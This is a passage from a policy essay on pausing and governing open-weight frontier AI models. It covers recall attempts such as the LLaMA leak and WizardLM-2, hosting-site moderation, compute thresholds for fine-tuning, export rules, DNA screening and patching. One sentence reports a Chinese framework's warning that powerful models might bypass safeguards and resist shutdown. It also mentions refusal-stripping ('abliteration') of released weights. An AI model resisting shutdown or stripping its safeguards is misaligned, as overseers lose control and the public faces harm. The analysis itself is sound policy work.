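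The US federal government has a voluntary review of closed frontier models for cyber risk. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that officials finished the framework after two months without publishing it, and that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a company's duty to reduce foreseeable risks shouldn't depend on its business decision to publish the weights. That objection is persuasive for a pause, because a review limited to closed models gives the government no early notice of open-weight releases, which it can't undo.

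Laws in California and New York cover open models, but neither requires a developer to get the state's permission to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has no exemption for published weights. These developers must report on a new model when they release it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Few open-weight start-ups earn enough for the heaviest duties to apply, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

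Export controls don't work on published weights, although the Commerce Department used them in June to make Anthropic switch off two models. The regulations exclude published technology and software, so once a developer has made something available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, nobody needs a licence to send it abroad. Officials are reluctant to narrow this exclusion because it protects ordinary science and open-source software. In any case, a Chinese company that trains a model in China and posts it online isn't exporting anything from the United States.

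**China** could stop releases by its own companies immediately. Webster has no doubt that the government has the means, and infers from its inaction that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, as Webster points out, next recommended strengthening risk awareness and ensuring security and controllability. Many observers took the speech as a settled choice in favor of open source, but Webster thinks it reflects a tension that Beijing hasn't resolved.

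Chinese regulators have so far focused on public online services within China. The national safety framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the framework's second version, which responded in part to the spread of open models, might preview later standards. According to the Bulgarian report, the third version, from September 2026, is the first to warn that the most powerful models might bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

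Webster thinks Beijing could change its mind after a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a proof of concept for an AI-designed pathogen. He thinks a threat to Communist Party rule is an unlikely trigger, because the government already watches domestic networks closely. Several Chinese experts have told him that American laboratories will meet the worst surprises first, so Chinese officials can wait and block an open release when they see trouble coming.

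If Chinese officials are waiting to learn from American experience, the threshold finding itself is the most useful thing a pause can give Beijing. They need to see the test results and method quickly, while the leading Chinese models are still some months short of the same ability. They could easily dismiss a bare announcement that American companies have paused as a commercial manoeuvre. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it serves China too. Withholding only weights that pass a stated biology test would be a much smaller concession for Beijing than stopping all open releases, and Chinese institutes could run the test themselves.

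## Acting on models that are already out

Holding back the next release does not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have. Two large companies have tried and failed to take back weights that had got out.

### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this incident the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

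Meta acted against websites that helped spread the leaked weights. Hugging Face removed pages that carried them, and in *Legal issue(s)* a staff member, osanseviero, asked Meta and the owner of one page to explain themselves publicly. Meta then sent GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) over a program that downloaded LLaMA from another server. GitHub took down the program and its many copies, 403 repositories in all. Neither site could remove the torrent or the files on people's own disks. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed commercial use, which made the leaked copies largely obsolete.

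In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, they wrote in a post that Android Authority reproduced. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The cloud company OctoAI had also begun offering the model to customers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company kept the model in its public demo under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

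Meta had a better legal position than Microsoft. It had never allowed the public to redistribute LLaMA, so it could claim that every copy infringed its copyright. Microsoft had released the largest WizardLM-2 model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so the people who reposted it were within their rights. Moonshot also lets people redistribute K3.1 Pro, so if it changed its mind, it could ask websites to delete the copies but probably couldn't force them to.

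### What an EU recall could reach

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The AI Act defines these terms only for complete AI systems. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching anyone else through the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it.

The developer of a closed model could do both in an afternoon. For GLM-5.3, the most Z.ai could do is delete its official page, ask hosting sites to delete their copies and tell its known customers to stop using the model. The Commission would have trouble justifying a fine for failing to do more, so a recall would probably require only a reasonable effort.

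Such a recall would mostly affect lawful users. A hospital or a bank would probably stop using the model, because it has lawyers, insurers and its own regulator, while a criminal group would carry on. If the danger is misuse, the Commission should first ask for measures that make the model harder for new users to get, and should leave alone lawful users who already run it safely.

### Model-hosting sites

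A site like Hugging Face can delete a model, restrict who may download it, or remove the features that make it easy to use. Hugging Face faced this choice in 2022 over GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had made by fine-tuning an open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that the site had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the model up if the maker added warnings and switched off the browser demo and one-click installation. The staff later blocked the model completely.

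The chief executive's suggestion may suit an open model near a threshold better than deletion would. Researchers and hospitals could still download the file, while people who can't install a model themselves would lose easy access to it. Deletion would remove the place where the developer posts warnings and safer versions.

Hosting sites can do more about modified versions, such as copies without refusals or copies with extra training in building exploits. A site can find exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and compressing a model changes nearly all the weights. A lightly fine-tuned model stays numerically close to its parent, so a site that holds both files could compare their weights. GitHub's removal of 403 repositories at once is a precedent for acting on a whole family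 of copies, though GitHub relied on Meta's assertion that most of them infringed.

Hosting sites have a poor record of enforcement. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users moved more than 5,000 image models that recreate real people to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. When a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, it removed some and left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company also removed models that imitated Xi singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. In a July 2026 letter to the company, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a test in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on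 the site readily undressed a woman in a photograph.

Deepfake tools are easier to recognise than a model that is good at hacking, since their makers usually advertise what they do. Hugging Face prohibits content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). Read literally, that rule might cover GLM-5.3, which the site hosts openly, and it would also cover many tools that defenders use. A regulator could help by giving hosting sites a list of specific models and versions, with test results, so that the sites don't have to decide for themselves what is dangerous.

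Even perfect enforcement by Hugging Face would miss torrents, private copies and sites in other countries. China blocks Hugging Face, so developers there also publish on domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Gorwa and Veale found that model marketplaces fell between the main platform laws and the main AI laws and were regulating themselves. A pause that depends on these sites needs to bind each of them by law or by written agreement.

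### How far size limits who can run a model

Few people can run the largest open models on their own equipment. GLM-5.3 is a 756 GB download, and a computer has to hold nearly all of it in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, so GLM-5.3 needs at least six of them, or in practice a standard server with eight. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, needs ten H200s even when compressed, which means two servers.

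An attacker can rent servers instead of buying them. At an illustrative $3 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $1,150 for a weekend and $17,000 for a month. The main obstacles to running GLM-5.3 are therefore finding a company that will rent out the machines and knowing how to set up the model. These are enough to stop most novices but not a criminal group with a technician.

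Even this limit weakens as smaller models catch up with larger ones. WizardLM's release notes claimed that its 7-billion-parameter version performed about as well as leading open models ten times its size. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most language benchmarks less than three years after GPT-3 came out. If the reduction in size from GPT-3 to LLaMA were repeated, a model of about 210 billion parameters would match Kimi K3, and its compressed weights would fit on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

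A small model that matches a big one on language benchmarks may still be worse at building exploits. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller models in their series, already do well in some hacking tests or run cheaply enough to use around the clock. Anyone whose plan depends on model size should assume it will work for a year at most, based on Epoch AI's estimate for consumer hardware.

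### Cloud companies that serve open models

Most people use very large open models through companies that host them. These companies see every request and can refuse, filter or report it, so they could restore the controls that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. A regulator could require companies that host models above the threshold to verify customers, filter dangerous requests and keep records. Fewer attackers could then use the models, because the least skilled depend most on ready-made services.

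Lawfare reports that the American government was weighing a blunter measure, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, along with export restrictions on Moonshot. Liability would probably lead cautious companies to drop Chinese models altogether, even though they are popular. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to many models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The same article reports that officials had so far not restricted the companies that make Chinese models.

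Cutting off hosted access would also hurt defenders. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's chief executive told Fortune that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). His business is built on open models, but the closed models' refusals that month support his point. A rule on filters should therefore let verified security teams use hosted models without them, as closed developers do for some customers.

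Filters on served models don't cover plain rented servers, where the cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but usually not which model is running. Inspecting customers' machines would reveal more, but it would seriously intrude on businesses that rent servers to keep their data private. Drafters would do better to leave plain rental alone below a certain size and accept that a competent criminal group can get around the filters.

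### Suppliers of computing power

Further training on the scale of Z.ai's needs far more computing power than running a model does, so suppliers of computing power can notice it more easily. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are probably the best chokepoint because few companies make them and a large order is hard to hide.

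On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American chips. Companies in China can't legally buy the most advanced ones, but they have been renting them abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip suppliers also need a licence to sell to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. VOA puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences.

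The rule took effect immediately, so it is too early to say how well it works. It might slow a Chinese laboratory that wanted to repeat Z.ai's post-training on rented American chips. It doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, chips a laboratory already has, or a criminal in Europe who rents a few machines. China's foreign ministry called it an overextension of national security and promised a response. A government that hopes Beijing will hold back dangerous weights has to weigh any delay from the rule against the loss of Chinese goodwill.

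Putting a company on the Entity List would do less about existing copies. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company, and licences are hard to get. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing might make DeepSeek's next model harder to train, but it wouldn't remove copies of the current one that people have already downloaded.

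### Governments and companies as buyers

Buyers can influence the companies that develop models, but they can't influence attackers. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported in November that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, DoorDash sends some internal work to Kimi, and the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, built one of their models on a version of Kimi. Two House committee chairmen are already investigating American companies' use of Chinese models.

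Disclosure would usefully tell security officials where a weakness in a popular model could do damage, but it wouldn't make anyone safer from an attacker who uses Kimi to write exploits. Disclosure also singles out models by country, so it would treat a carefully tested Chinese model as worse than an untested American one.

A government health service or defence ministry could refuse to buy products built on an open model unless the developer had let an independent institute test the model before publication and had agreed to delay release if the results were bad. This wouldn't affect weights that are already public, but it would give developers a commercial reason to hold back the next ones. It would affect Amazon and Mistral, which sell to large organisations, more than a start-up whose users download the model for free.

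### Which fine-tuning a pause should restrict

Drafters of a pause also have to decide whether people may keep training the open models they have. GLM-5.3 shows how much such training can add to a model's capabilities. A pause could forbid all fine-tuning, only fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of computing power, only training in hazardous domains, or only publishing the results.

The paused companies need a strict rule, whatever drafters decide for outsiders. If the pause covers only models trained from scratch, a closed developer could download K3.1 Pro, post-train it for three months and call that fine-tuning. The pause should cover any large-scale training by its members, on anyone's weights.

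For everybody else, a complete ban on further training would be a mistake. It would outlaw a hospital's adaptation of a model to its own records and most of the 170,000 models that outsiders have built from Qwen. Nobody could enforce the ban on private machines, and it might not cover abliteration, which edits the weights directly instead of training the model. Licence terms are not much help either. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

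The EU already uses a computing-power threshold to determine who is responsible for a modified model, but the threshold doesn't forbid anything. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with legal duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they can't find out or estimate how much went into the original, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

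The examples below assume that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that the original is an open model with systemic risk. In one column, its developer has kept the training compute secret. In the other, the developer has published a figure of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which moves the compute threshold to 2 × 10²⁵.

| Who modifies the model | Chips and time | Operations | Provider if the figure is secret? | Provider if the figure is public? |
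|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital group adapting it to medical records | 64 chips, 14 days | 7.7 × 10²² | No, at about 2% of the line | No |
| A start-up practising it on software tasks | 2,000 chips, 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No, at about 26% of the line |

If the start-up becomes a provider, its duties for the modified model are much the same as the original developer's duties for the original. The table also shows an odd incentive. The start-up has duties only because the original developer kept its compute figure secret, and the threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. Someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could use 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations without becoming a provider, more than three times the amount that triggers systemic-risk duties for someone training a model from scratch.

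California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, set a fixed threshold for when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken on those duties for the result. Below that threshold, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified versions. The bill would also have required developers to be able to fully shut down the copies of a model under their control. Limiting the requirement to those copies was an implicit concession that nobody can recall the others.

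Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to every threshold based on computing power. OpenAI's extra training in biology made gpt-oss better at the subject, and an attacker could probably fine-tune a small model on dangerous material with far less computing power than either threshold. Even 330 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the number allowed under the Commerce Department's new rule, would take nearly four months to reach the EU's lower threshold.

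A rule limited to hazardous domains would address that objection. It could forbid training a model to build exploits or give practical help with pathogens, but exempt government institutes and approved laboratories, which need to do this training to test how dangerous a model could become. The rule would be hard to enforce because nobody sees what a private user trains on. The boundary would also be hard to draw in cyber, since training a model on general software tasks can improve its hacking. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for something harmless.

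A restriction on sharing is much easier to enforce, because people who share a model have to put it somewhere. It would target the step that lets thousands of novices use what one expert made, and it would not affect private work, including most medical and commercial uses. It would also miss a criminal group or well-funded laboratory that trains a model and keeps it private.

The most workable approach is probably to ban publishing versions that have added ability in the domain that triggered the pause, or that have had their refusals removed, and to require developers to report any further training above a computing threshold. The threshold should be a fixed number well below the EU's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, because it would serve to alert testers and reporting is a small burden for a company. Other fine-tuning could continue as before. If the pause concerns loss of control, the reporting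 requirement matters more than the ban, since the danger would come from whoever has enough computing power to build a much stronger system.

### Measures that work against any model

Some defences don't depend on which model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. A novice with a feasible protocol for recovering a virus still needs the genetic material, so screening can stop an attack even if all of the model's filters have failed.

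Screening has large gaps, however. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily, but other suppliers may not. A customer can also split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that none sees all of it, or buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI design tools to rewrite toxins so that they no longer resembled the listed sequences, and widely used screening software missed many of the new versions until its makers updated it.

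Under a framework the American government issued in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises, and for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Anyone planning a pause over a biology threshold should check what officials have issued since and whether it binds private buyers as well as federally funded ones. If it doesn't, a law requiring suppliers to screen every order would be one of the most useful a legislature could pass during the pause.

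For cyberattacks, the equivalent is installing fixes sooner. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers install a fix every 14 days, and an attacker with an open model needs two days to turn the published fix into a working attack. The average computer is exposed for about 18 days. If restrictions on models delayed the attacker by three more days, the exposure would fall to about 16 days. If owners updated twice as fast instead, it would fall to about eight.

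Public rules are only starting to adapt to this. Since 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of weaknesses that attackers are already using, and federal civilian agencies normally have two weeks to fix a newly listed one. Those two weeks therefore begin only after someone has attacked, which is late if a model can build the attack within days of the fix's release. For internet-facing software, it would be better to count from the release of the fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply security updates for products with digital elements, but only from December 2027. Hospitals also run scanners and other equipment that will never get an update, and the only protection for these is to keep them on a separate network.
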